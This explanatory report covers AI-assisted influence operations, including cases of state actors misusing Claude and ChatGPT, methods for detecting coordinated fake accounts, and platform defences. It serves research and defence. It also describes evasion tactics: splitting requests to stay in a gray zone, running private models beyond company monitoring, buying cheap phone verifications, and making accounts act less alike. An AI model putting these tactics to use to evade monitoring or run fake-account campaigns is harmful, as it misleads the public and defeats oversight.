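The operation with the firmest Category Four rating used AI in an ordinary way. A Russian-speaking coordinator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude turn talking points into scripts and posts for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. Investigators cited by Anthropic say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The material praised Russia, attacked France and passed as the work of Central African journalists. The coordinator also used Claude to write contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to recommend which employees to fire.

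Unlike a new X account, a radio station already has listeners. Schroeder and colleagues cite a survey of 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025 that found radio was the most widely used news source. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. In such places, one person with a chatbot and a transmitter may reach more people than the Malaysian platform's thousand accounts could. Anthropic gives no audience figures for the station, so nobody can say how many people heard or believed the scripts.

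Four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media outlets, including Sputnik and RT, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one item went on air. It did not assign these cases a Breakout category and could not determine how much of the outlets' output had involved Claude. One Telegram post that matched the material had only about 2,000 views.

In "Fish Food", one ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on separate X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are too few to confirm this, but the result fits the earlier finding that state campaigns depend on outside accounts for most of their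 audience.

The categories should be treated with caution. "Trolling Stone" ranks above "Fish Food" because a few of its articles appeared on news sites, even though its Facebook posts usually got fewer than ten reactions. The Bangladeshi videos got a Three because they appeared on several platforms. Anthropic found no wider audience for them, however, so a Two might fit Nimmo's definition better. Each company also rates its own cases, and the ratings measure only how far material spread.

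### What operators claim and what others observed

Some of the largest figures for the size of these operations come from the operators themselves. A ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forged documents and false complaints against dissidents. They also mentioned work with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that an organisation can run on its own computers.

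OpenAI could confirm parts of the user's account. The user described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and investigators found an X account from the right month that called itself his funeral committee. They also found the hashtags from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The campaign's YouTube videos got at most four views each.

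In the user's own statistics, one unit reported over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. This admission is more believable than a boast would be, because officials have a reason to exaggerate success to their superiors. The reports also claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. OpenAI could not verify all such claims, but if they are true, the operation may have done more by silencing critics than by persuading anyone. The humans who ran it used AI for writing, translation and monitoring, which puts it somewhere between content production and managed personas.

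In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, about a system for profiling people and sending them tailored propaganda through lifelike personas. The documents referred to profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network.

The GoLaxy documents describe personas that adapt to their targets, which would put the system near the top level of AI use if the description is accurate. But the documents show only what GoLaxy built or hoped to sell, and a profile of a politician shows only that someone collected data. Neither shows how many accounts were active or whether any voter read their posts, so there is no sound basis for assigning GoLaxy a Breakout category. The same caution applies to the Malaysian platform, because its makers advertised it as "military-grade" and its high view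 counts came from their own dashboard.

### The US midterms

Less than three weeks before the November 2026 US midterms, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia had been the most aggressive foreign operator online and that China and Iran were also active, according to people familiar with US intelligence who spoke to Bloomberg. Officials worried that these countries would use chatbots to plan campaigns and choose audiences, but it was not clear that they were doing so to target the midterms.

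Iranian agents posed as American critics of the Republicans earlier in the year. In August, Meta exposed dozens of Iranian accounts that pretended to be Americans and used AI for political posts and memes, according to Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026). The accounts may have belonged to the same campaign as the agents. Russian bots that inflated view counts and a false video about James Talarico followed in the autumn.

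This is good evidence of attempts to influence Americans during an election year. No published finding appears to link AI agents to a change in the election result or in voters' willingness to accept it.

### What the threat reports miss

An AI company can see how people use its own models but not how they use a competitor's. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used other companies' tools to make videos in 2025. The campaign against Takaichi is a clearer example. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and the operators apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of this only because the user returned to ask for help with a progress report.

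When operators run models on their own computers, no company can read the prompts or shut the system down. The agents in the newspaper investigation ran this way, so the most autonomous campaigns may be the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic are least able to find.

The lack of swarms in AI companies' reports is weak evidence that none exist, because the companies can't monitor models run on private computers. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60 of 100 operations use monitored commercial models and 40 use models on private computers. Autonomous agents run ten of the 40 and none of the 60. If the companies catch and publish half of the operations on their own models, their reports will cover 30 operations, none of them autonomous, even though 10% of all operations are.

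Anthropic says that most of the influence-operation content it discovered drew little or no real engagement. But it often detects operations while people are still preparing them, and it loses sight of the material once it leaves Claude. It also says that in several cases it intervened before an operation could build an audience. Some of those operations might have failed anyway, but others might have grown, so their low reach is not a fair estimate of what uninterrupted operations achieve.

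Careless operators are also easier to catch. The Iranian users repeatedly told Claude where they worked, and the Bangladeshi operator put "fake news" in the name of the program. Someone who asks only for a translation or a simple website reveals far less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" where a request could be innocent or abusive. Skilled operators can stay in that zone by splitting their work into harmless-looking requests.

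Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity it found, so those nine operations are not a reliable basis for estimating how common each technique is. Companies can also have a stake in the cases they report. OpenAI's June report concerned a campaign against data centres and OpenAI itself. The evidence of Chinese involvement may be sound, but readers could wrongly conclude that opposition to data centres in the US is mostly foreign. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and found no sign that the campaign had shifted opinion.

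Social media platforms have a different limitation, because they see the accounts but often not the software behind them. Jackson and Hendrix mention in the introduction to their interview that X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts. That network is far larger than any in the companies' reports, but its size does not show whether agents ran it. Jackson adds that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. That would leave the public more dependent on what private companies can see and decide to disclose.

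## How coordinated accounts are detected

An investigator who suspects that one operator runs forty accounts in a town's forum can examine how each account behaves, the text it posts, and what the accounts have in common. These shared features are the most important evidence of a false majority, because each account may look ordinary by itself.

### Judging one account at a time

A bot classifier uses data about a single account, such as how often it posts, at what hours and how many followers it has, to score how likely the account is to be automated. Developers train it on accounts already labelled as bots or humans. Varol and colleagues used classifiers like this to estimate how common bots were on Twitter.

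Automation is a poor guide to coordination. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) reports bot scores for three sets of Twitter accounts in which it identifies coordinated groups. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the three sets most coordinated accounts scored as human. Troll farm accounts whose staff type every post would also score as human.

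Classifiers also learn the habits of the operators they were trained on. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested several detectors on 20 campaigns that Twitter had exposed. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the fake accounts and most of its flags are right. Detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 on campaigns by the state they had been trained on and 0.52 to 0.55 on campaigns by a different state, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

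Detectors that judged accounts individually lost the most performance when tested on an unfamiliar operator. One that read only an account's posts fell from 0.88 to 0.52, while two that also used connections between accounts still scored 0.70 and 0.79. No operator in these archives was trying to evade these detectors, so a change of operator was enough to cause the loss.

### Rare fakes and false alarms

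Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Its sensitivity is the share of fake accounts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of real accounts that it leaves alone. The share of its flags that are right also depends on how common fakes are:

share of flags that are right = fake accounts flagged / (fake accounts flagged + real accounts flagged)

Suppose that 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 49,500, or 5%, of the 990,000 real ones. Only 16% of the 59,000 flagged accounts are fake. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about five real accounts for each fake one.

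In a test with equal numbers of fake and real accounts, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right, and its F1 score would be 0.95, compared with 0.28 on the platform. Tian and Rizoiu used balanced test sets, as many researchers do, so even their best scores are a poor guide to how many real people a platform would suspend by mistake.

If 1% of accounts are fake, the detector would need a specificity of just over 99% for half its flags to be right. The 2022 survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* put the average published estimate of the share of fake accounts on Twitter at about 12.5%. At that rate, 73% of the original detector's flags would be right.

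A second detector can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it were equally accurate and examined the 59,000 flagged accounts, it would flag 9,025 of the fakes and 2,475 of the real accounts, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the errors overlap, because both detectors may flag a retired man who posts about politics all day in clumsy English.

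### How well people recognise bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted positions on topics such as a wealth tax, and their software had learned by trial and error to gain influence without triggering an automatic detector. At the end of each day, participants reported the accounts they thought were bots and received a bonus for accuracy.

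The 86 active participants had an F1 score of about 0.45. Someone who reported all 305 accounts would have scored 0.42, by catching every bot and being right about a quarter of the time. Native English speakers scored higher (0.52) than other participants (0.15). Some other comparisons are hard to believe, such as 0.07 for people with a master's degree and 0.54 for the 14 people without one.

According to La Gatta and colleagues, people in earlier studies were also usually wrong about more than half of the accounts they called bots. Combining participants' reports with software predictions worked better than using either alone, so user reports are still worth collecting. But these bots weren't language-model agents, and an agent that can hold a conversation would probably be harder to spot.

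### Detecting AI-written text

A text detector estimates the probability that a language model wrote a piece of text. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to pick likelier words than people do. A twenty-word post gives such a detector very little evidence.

One remedy is to judge all of an account's posts together. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs two text detectors on every post and summarises the scores for the account, including the average, the spread and the share of posts above a threshold. If the errors on individual posts were random, averaging the scores of 100 posts would reduce the error to a tenth. Averaging would not help someone whose careful second-language English looks machine-written in every post.

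Coordinated accounts are easier to detect when the investigator has plenty of text from the model they use. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had a language model imitate 100 real Telegram channels, then trained a classifier to tell the imitations from the real posts. Its AUC was 0.96, meaning it would rank a random imitation as more artificial than a random real post 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this may reflect differences in subject matter, because the same method could also distinguish earlier real posts from later ones, with an AUC of 0.66. An investigator who doesn't know which model an operator uses has no such training examples, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that AI-text detectors have limited reliability on short posts in several languages.

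Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not tell fake accounts from real ones, because real people also use chatbots to translate or tidy up what they write. Suppose that 20% of the 990,000 real users in the earlier example did so, and that all 10,000 fake accounts used AI. The detector would flag 208,000 accounts, and about 5% of them would be fake. AI companies have much better evidence when they can match a public post to text in their own records, as OpenAI has done.

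### Finding accounts that act alike

Pacheco and colleagues developed a general method for finding coordinated groups. It assumes that unconnected people behave somewhat independently, so a surprising resemblance between accounts suggests coordination. The method takes records of what each account did and returns clusters of accounts that probably acted together, without requiring anyone to label accounts in advance.

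1. Link each account to the items it shared. An item can be a web page, a hashtag, an image or someone else's post.
2. Give rare items more weight. Two accounts that share a front-page story have little in common, whereas two that share an obscure blog may have a lot. The usual weighting is called TF-IDF.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. Cosine similarity is 0 if two accounts share no items and 1 if they share the same items in the same proportions.
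4. Keep only the links between accounts that are improbably similar.
5. Extract clusters of accounts that the remaining links connect.

In the version of TF-IDF that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, an item's weight for an account is

weight = times the account shared it × ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. The similarity of accounts A and B is then

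similarity = sum over all items of (A's weight × B's weight) / (length of A × length of B)

where an account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts. Three of them, which appear to belong to a nurse, a mechanic and a student, each share some web pages once.

| Page | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Nurse | Mechanic | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
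| National news story about the vote count | 500 | 1.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure blog alleging fraud | 4 | 5.53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Petition for a recount | 50 | 3.04 | No | Yes | No |
| Obscure blog on local history | 4 | 5.53 | No | No | Yes |

The nurse and the mechanic have the news story and the fraud blog in common, so their similarity is

(1.10² + 5.53²) / (5.63 × 6.40) ≈ 0.88

The nurse and the student have only the news story in common, and their similarity is 0.04. Without the weighting it would have been 0.50, because the news story was one of the two pages each of them shared.

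In two of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of links. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so this cutoff would leave at most about 2,500 links. If the mechanic had strong links to both the nurse and an account posing as a young mother, all three would form one cluster, even if the nurse and the mother had shared nothing in common. One shared blog is weak evidence of coordination, so researchers leave out accounts with little activity. When comparing retweets, Pacheco and colleagues included only accounts with at least ten.

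*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) changed the fourth step by keeping accounts that resembled many other well-connected accounts, instead of keeping the strongest individual connections. It also merged five networks, based on retweets, rapid retweets, shared links, hashtag sequences and similar text. No single behaviour was enough to find the accounts in every country's operations. The shared-link network included 94% of the accounts in Russian operations but only 44% of those in a Cuban one, while the merged network included 84% to 97% of the accounts for every country studied.

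Researchers have since applied the method beyond Twitter. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) adapts it to video and uses strict filters to avoid flagging legitimate users. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) compares the links that accounts shared on different platforms before the 2024 US election.

### When similarity is surprising

Keeping the top 0.5% of links has an obvious weakness, which is that every network has a top 0.5%, including one made up entirely of unconnected people. Silva and colleagues therefore estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance. Their null model approximates a shuffle of all the shared items among the accounts, in which active accounts remain active and popular items remain popular. It produces 100,000 chance similarities for each combination of activity levels, and

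p = (1 + number of chance similarities at least as high as the real one) / 100,001

If 40 of the chance similarities were at least as high, p would be about 0.0004.

Correcting for activity matters a great deal for active accounts, because two accounts that use hashtags hundreds of times will nearly always overlap on the popular ones. In data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, so most random pairs with that much activity would have been more alike.

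A low p-value for one pair is weak evidence. Among 499,500 pairs of independent accounts, about 5,000 would have p-values below 0.01 by chance. The method therefore multiplies each pair's p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplies the results across all the pairs that include a given account. An account that is slightly too similar to many others can be more suspicious than one with a single close match.

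### Tests on known operations

Tests of coordination detection use accounts that Twitter attributed to state operations, mixed with ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags at the same time. Luceri and colleagues found that the thresholds researchers had been using performed poorly, with average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61, while their merged network averaged 0.83. When they trained a classifier on the merged network, more than 95% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the operations, but in a test that pooled all the countries, it missed about 30% of the operations' accounts.

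Silva and colleagues' best variant scored an average of 0.75 over nine operations, but its results varied widely. It separated the accounts of one Venezuelan operation from ordinary accounts almost perfectly (1.0), but did worse than chance on one Iranian operation (0.34), where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the fake ones. The scores also leave out accounts with too little shared activity to compare, which by the paper's counts were about half of the 9,822 operation accounts.

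Some groups may be undetectable in principle. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out how strong a group's signal must be for a test to notice it. They test whether each pair of accounts acted on the same items unusually close together in time, and define the signal as the average of −ln(p) − 1 over the pairs in the group. It is 0 for independent accounts. For a small group of k accounts among n, a practical test needs

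signal > √n / (k − 1)

Detecting 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000 requires a signal of about 1, or a typical p-value of 0.13 instead of the 0.37 expected from independent accounts. Detecting 10 requires a signal of about 11, or a typical p-value of roughly 1 in 180,000. Checking every possible group of ten could detect weaker signals, but there are far too many groups to check.

Coordinated accounts are easier to detect in a smaller population. Detecting ten accounts among 400 requires a signal of only 2.2, or a typical p-value of about 0.04. An investigator who already suspects one county's forum therefore has a better chance than one who scans a whole platform. These figures are rough because the formula describes large, idealised networks with a single uniform group.

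Iannucci and colleagues' method reached a median F1 of 0.62 on 26 real operations when it compared accounts by the posts they had reposted. The best earlier method had reached 0.39, though the two evaluations were not identical and the new method was given the number of operation accounts to find. In networks where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible, the median F1 was at most 0.04.

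Almost every network studied also contained unusually dense clusters, whether or not those clusters were the coordinated operation. This is a serious problem for the many studies that treat a dense cluster as a sign of coordination, including the cross-platform study of the 2024 election, because nearly any large set of political accounts will contain some group that looks suspicious on a network diagram.

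### What language models change

With language models, coordinated accounts no longer need to copy each other's text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how this affects detection by planting fictional campaigns, written by a language model, among 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. A detector for identical text found campaigns that copied and pasted but did no better than chance when each channel used its own wording. Detectors for shared links and simultaneous posting likewise worked only on campaigns that did those things. Earlier operations often left these three signs because varying the text, links and timing took staff time.

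A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign that posted its message often, even when half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. When campaigns posted their message rarely, it still ranked their channels as more suspicious than most real ones, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

Other signals may persist because they come from the operation itself rather than from its writing:

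- Shared goals. Accounts that exist to make one position look popular have to keep expressing it, however varied the wording.
- Shared targets. They have to appear in the same threads or under the same hashtags to look like a majority there. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated in 2020 that operators would paraphrase with language models, and suggested looking at hashtag sequences for this reason.
- Shared infrastructure. Someone has to register, pay for and log in to the accounts, which can leave traces that a platform can see.
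- Account histories. Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had passed usernames among themselves, including 23 that took the same name within five days. An operator can buy older accounts, as IntelEye did, but an account that changes owners may also change its habits.

It is reasonable to expect these signals to survive, but researchers have tested this mostly on operations from before language models were widely used. Some evidence comes from the simulation in which ten AI agents campaigned among forty ordinary ones, where better coordination made the campaign easier to detect. Orlando and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of what the agents re-shared, using the same TF-IDF weighting as in the example above. It was 0.11 for ordinary agents, 0.28 for campaign agents that had only a common goal, 0.31 for those that knew their teammates and 0.35 for those that planned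 together.

Real adversaries may evade detection better than these agents, which were instructed to promote a candidate and faced no penalty for being obvious. An operator that loses accounts whenever they look too similar has a reason to make them behave less alike. A similarity of 0.35 might also go unnoticed on a real platform, because accounts can be that similar by chance. In the Cuban data, the median similarity expected by chance was about 0.2 for pairs of accounts with ten hashtag uses each and above 0.9 for pairs with 500 uses each.

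An operator can try to hide coordination by having accounts avoid one another's threads or rarely post the same message, but such accounts are less able to create the impression that everyone agrees.

### Genuine movements that look coordinated

People who support the same cause often post the same links and slogans and oppose the same people. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) note that viral trends, memes and shared identities can all make accounts act alike without any organiser. In their data on Britain's 2019 general election, they could identify coordinated accounts but could not establish whether any were fake.

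The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterms contained 404 accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags in favour of stricter gun laws. The posts came from an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after fatal shootings. The accounts were coordinated, but the network cannot show whether their owners were real supporters who had signed up. Share buttons on news sites create a similar problem because they give thousands of strangers the same text to post.

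Apparent coordination can disappear when suspected accounts are compared with ordinary ones. Earlier studies had suggested that states were coordinating their Twitter operations with one another. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Iannucci et al., 2025) re-examined this using five kinds of shared behaviour and reports that the statistical evidence vanished once the analysis included ordinary accounts discussing the same subjects.

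Detectors can also wrongly flag some political groups more often than others. At the setting needed to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest planted Telegram campaign, the meaning-based detector also flagged 17% of the real channels. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector based on similar wording had the opposite bias during the war between Iran and Israel, when it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that these detectors pick out communities whose members relay the same sources, and recommend reporting each community's errors separately.

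People persuaded by a campaign are especially likely to look like part of it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a fully simulated version of Telegram, where some ordinary channels restated the campaign's claims in their own words. The detector wrongly flagged several of those channels. A platform that removed everyone who repeated a planted claim would silence real people for their opinions.

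### Outside checks without platform data

Researchers outside the platforms could run these tests because Twitter once published the accounts it removed. According to Luceri and colleagues, it released more than 141 datasets on operations from 21 countries. Other researchers used its search service for academics to collect ordinary accounts for comparison. Twitter, now called X, ended free academic access in 2023. Telegram publishes no data about removals. Silva and colleagues conclude that most platforms' lack of transparency makes it "extremely difficult to obtain empirical data on past and ongoing information operations".

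The benchmarks for detecting coordinated accounts are old. Between 2018 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Twitter released the data on the 20 campaigns that Tian and Rizoiu used. Doing well on this data shows only that a detector can find the troll farms and bot networks of the 2010s.

The labels have problems too. Luceri and colleagues point out that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly how it identified the accounts. If Twitter mostly caught careless operators, a detector that reproduces its decisions will look accurate while missing the careful ones. Iannucci and colleagues found some support for this worry. Their method worked best when it ignored people's daily routines and the way popular posts spread, which suggests the labelled accounts made little effort to imitate normal timing. The comparison accounts may also be too easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, because researchers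 collected at most 100 posts from each.

Researchers can get reliable labels by planting artificial campaigns among real posts, but replacing the real posts with simulated ones did not work. In the fully simulated Telegram, every detector performed close to chance or worse, because the ordinary channels all ran on one language model and were about 40 times more alike than real channels. Accounts on real platforms might also become somewhat more alike if many users write with the same few chatbots.

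Platforms can combine public evidence with login and payment records, which can tie accounts to one operator. A collection of public posts would not include those records, even where researchers have a legal right to request data. When X announces that it has removed 200,000 accounts, outsiders usually cannot check whether the accounts were coordinated or how many belonged to real people.

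## What platforms and AI companies can do

AI agents can write convincingly and change tactics when a platform detects them, so defences that look for clumsy text or fixed scripts are becoming less effective. Other measures limit how many accounts one operator can hold, how long those accounts last or how much influence each one has. These limits can work even against fluent agents, but they also burden honest users somewhat.

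### Removing networks

A platform can delete a coordinated network if it can identify the accounts by shared behaviour or login records, even when their posts are well written.

Removal counts don't show how soon operators return, but the cost of returning is easy to estimate. If an operator keeps N accounts running, each lasts L days and a replacement costs p, then

daily cost of replacements = N × p / L

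Phone verification for a fake US account costs about $0.26. An operator with 1,000 accounts that last 30 days each would spend about $9 a day verifying replacements. If the platform removed every account after one day, the operator would spend $260 a day, which a government could easily afford.

If a platform removes an agent's account quickly, the agent can't spend months building relationships and becoming a familiar member of a forum. That ability might be one of agents' main advantages over older bots. Operators may respond by buying old accounts or keeping new ones quiet for a while.

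Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, often before users encounter them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The count could be high because Reddit catches most fake accounts or because people create them faster than it can delete them, so users' exposure is a better measure. In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Reddit reports that better automated systems reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% in a year. That figure covers all spam, including marketing, so it doesn't show whether users saw less content from political networks.

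Enforcement harms honest users mainly through wrongful suspensions. When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones, so platforms need stronger evidence to delete an account than to, say, ask its owner to pass a check. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* notes that the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, will for the first time examine its approach to disabling accounts.

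### What a fake account costs

Platforms try to make it hard to create accounts in bulk, but puzzles that ask users to pick out traffic lights no longer do this. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in one widely used puzzle system with no more attempts than a person needs.

Most platforms also text a code to a new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column below shows the cost of verifying 400 accounts, enough to create a tie in the earlier example of the 1,000-person forum.

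| Country | One verification | 400 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,972 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,296 |
| United States | $0.26 | $104 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $40 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $32 |

When researchers bought verification for fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. At a 21% success rate, an operator would need about 1,900 attempts to get 400 working accounts. Even if the operator paid $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, the total would be only about $500. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

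Operators often don't need an account from the country they are targeting. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, fake account prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that operators need local phone numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp because users can see which country a number comes from. The prices don't show who was buying, but this explanation fits the difference between platforms.

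It also suggests that showing an account's country can raise an operator's costs. X began doing this in 2025, although many vendors sell ways around it. Even an accurate country label does little when a US verification costs 25 cents.

One phone number can often verify several accounts, which makes each one cheaper. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculated how much this saves. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has further costs of c, then g accounts cost

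total = K × (g/m, rounded up) + g × c

The prices below are for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014, the last time a study reported all the necessary figures together. With SIM cards at $0.42, five accounts per card and $0.0057 for each account's email address and puzzle, 60 accounts cost $5.38. Assuming that every account needed its own $0.14 verification code would give an estimate of $8.74. With the cheapest SIM cards, that estimate would be 4.3 times the actual cost.

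A higher price for single codes can therefore hurt honest users more than operators. In this example, a one-cent increase would cost an honest user a cent and an operator with SIM cards nothing. Limiting each number to three accounts would raise the operator's cost to $8.74 without charging anyone who has only one account, though it would inconvenience some people who keep several accounts on one phone. The main problem is that $8.74 is still very little for 60 accounts. The limit also applies to only one platform, and one SIM card can be used on hundreds of them.

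Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees. A fee of a dollar a month would cost the operator of 400 accounts $400 every month, about four times the one-off cost of US verification. But honest users would have to pay too, and some couldn't afford it.

### Limits on new and busy accounts

Platforms can also limit how often an account posts. In the forum example, 100 agents that posted four times each had the same share of posts as 400 agents that posted once. With a limit of one post per account, the operator would need 400 verified accounts instead of 100 to get that share, raising the cost from $26 to $104. A limit doesn't reveal which accounts are fake, because agents can easily keep to a human pace. It also restricts people who reply to everyone in a thread.

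Restricting new accounts has a similar drawback. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts how Friedman and Resnick showed that a community has to distrust newcomers when pseudonyms are easy to create. An operator can get around the restriction by creating accounts months before a vote and letting software keep them active, but someone who joins the night before to ask where to vote can't wait for it to lift.

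### Taking away money and reach

Platforms can refuse to pay for engagement they believe is fake. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn advertising revenue. Such a rule can discourage people who run fake accounts for advertising income, but governments and agencies with paying clients don't need that income.

Fake engagement is cheap. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 90,000 views or 200 comments. A platform that subtracts fake views and likes from its counts makes them worthless to the buyer. This is safer than punishing the account that received them, because people could buy fake likes for their rivals to get them punished.

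Platforms have mixed incentives to act against fake accounts, because these accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish audited figures for bot traffic.

Ranking software can also discount coordinated signals. In the simple feed model described earlier, 100 fake likes would add 500 views instead of 5,000 if the software gave suspected coordinated engagements a tenth of the normal weight. Wrongly discounting a user's likes does less harm than wrongly suspending them, because they can still post. But they may never find out that their likes count for less, and so can't appeal.

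An operator can respond by having each account like many unrelated posts, so that its accounts no longer look alike. Some methods address this by ranking accounts on who trusts them instead of what they do. SybilRank, for example, starts from accounts the platform knows to be honest and passes trust along their social connections, so fake accounts receive little trust if few real users are connected to them.

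Cheng and Friedman proved that any reputation system that treats all accounts symmetrically, with no trusted starting point, gives someone a way to gain by adding fake accounts. To prevent this, a platform has to choose which accounts to trust first.

Detection methods based on trust between users assume that fake accounts have few real friends, but conversational agents could change that. An agent that chats with members of a gardening group for six months may gain many genuine connections and the trust that comes with them. Other research has found that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat some of these methods. Among honest users, newcomers and people with few connections are most likely to be disadvantaged, because they also receive little trust.

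### Proof of personhood

Platforms could check accounts using proof of personhood instead of phone numbers. Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human without necessarily revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link that person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer cooperate.

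These requirements may seem contradictory, because a site has to recognise someone who signs up twice without knowing who they are. One common design works like this:

1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, that they are real and haven't enrolled before. The issuer signs a credential, which the person keeps on a phone along with a secret number that the issuer never sees.
2. When the person joins a site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the person holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
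3. The phone also sends a tag, H(secret, site name), where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The proof shows that the phone calculated the tag correctly.

If the same person tries to open a second account on the site, the phone produces the same tag, and the site can refuse. On another site the tag is different, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same user.

A credential of this kind doesn't depend on how well an agent writes, and it doesn't stop a person from letting an agent run their account. It only limits the number of accounts:

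accounts per person ≤ credentials per person × accounts allowed per credential

Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers of personhood credentials, so that no single issuer has too much power. But this can also let one person hold several accounts. If a person can get one credential from each of three issuers and a forum allows one account per credential, an operator needs credentials from 134 people to run 400 accounts, rather than from 400 people with a single issuer.

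### Rented credentials

An operator can pay people for the use of their credentials. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) documents this in Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person one account, one vote and equal rewards. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so even the quickest people could maintain only two or three accounts.

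These tests kept bots out during the period studied, August 2019 to May 2022. Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings, which the owner could withdraw by giving up verified status. This discouraged account sales because buyers risked losing the account as soon as they had paid.

Instead, Idena participants solved the puzzles and then gave "puppeteers" access to their accounts' secret keys, sometimes for payment. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, but the findings reflect poorly on the project.

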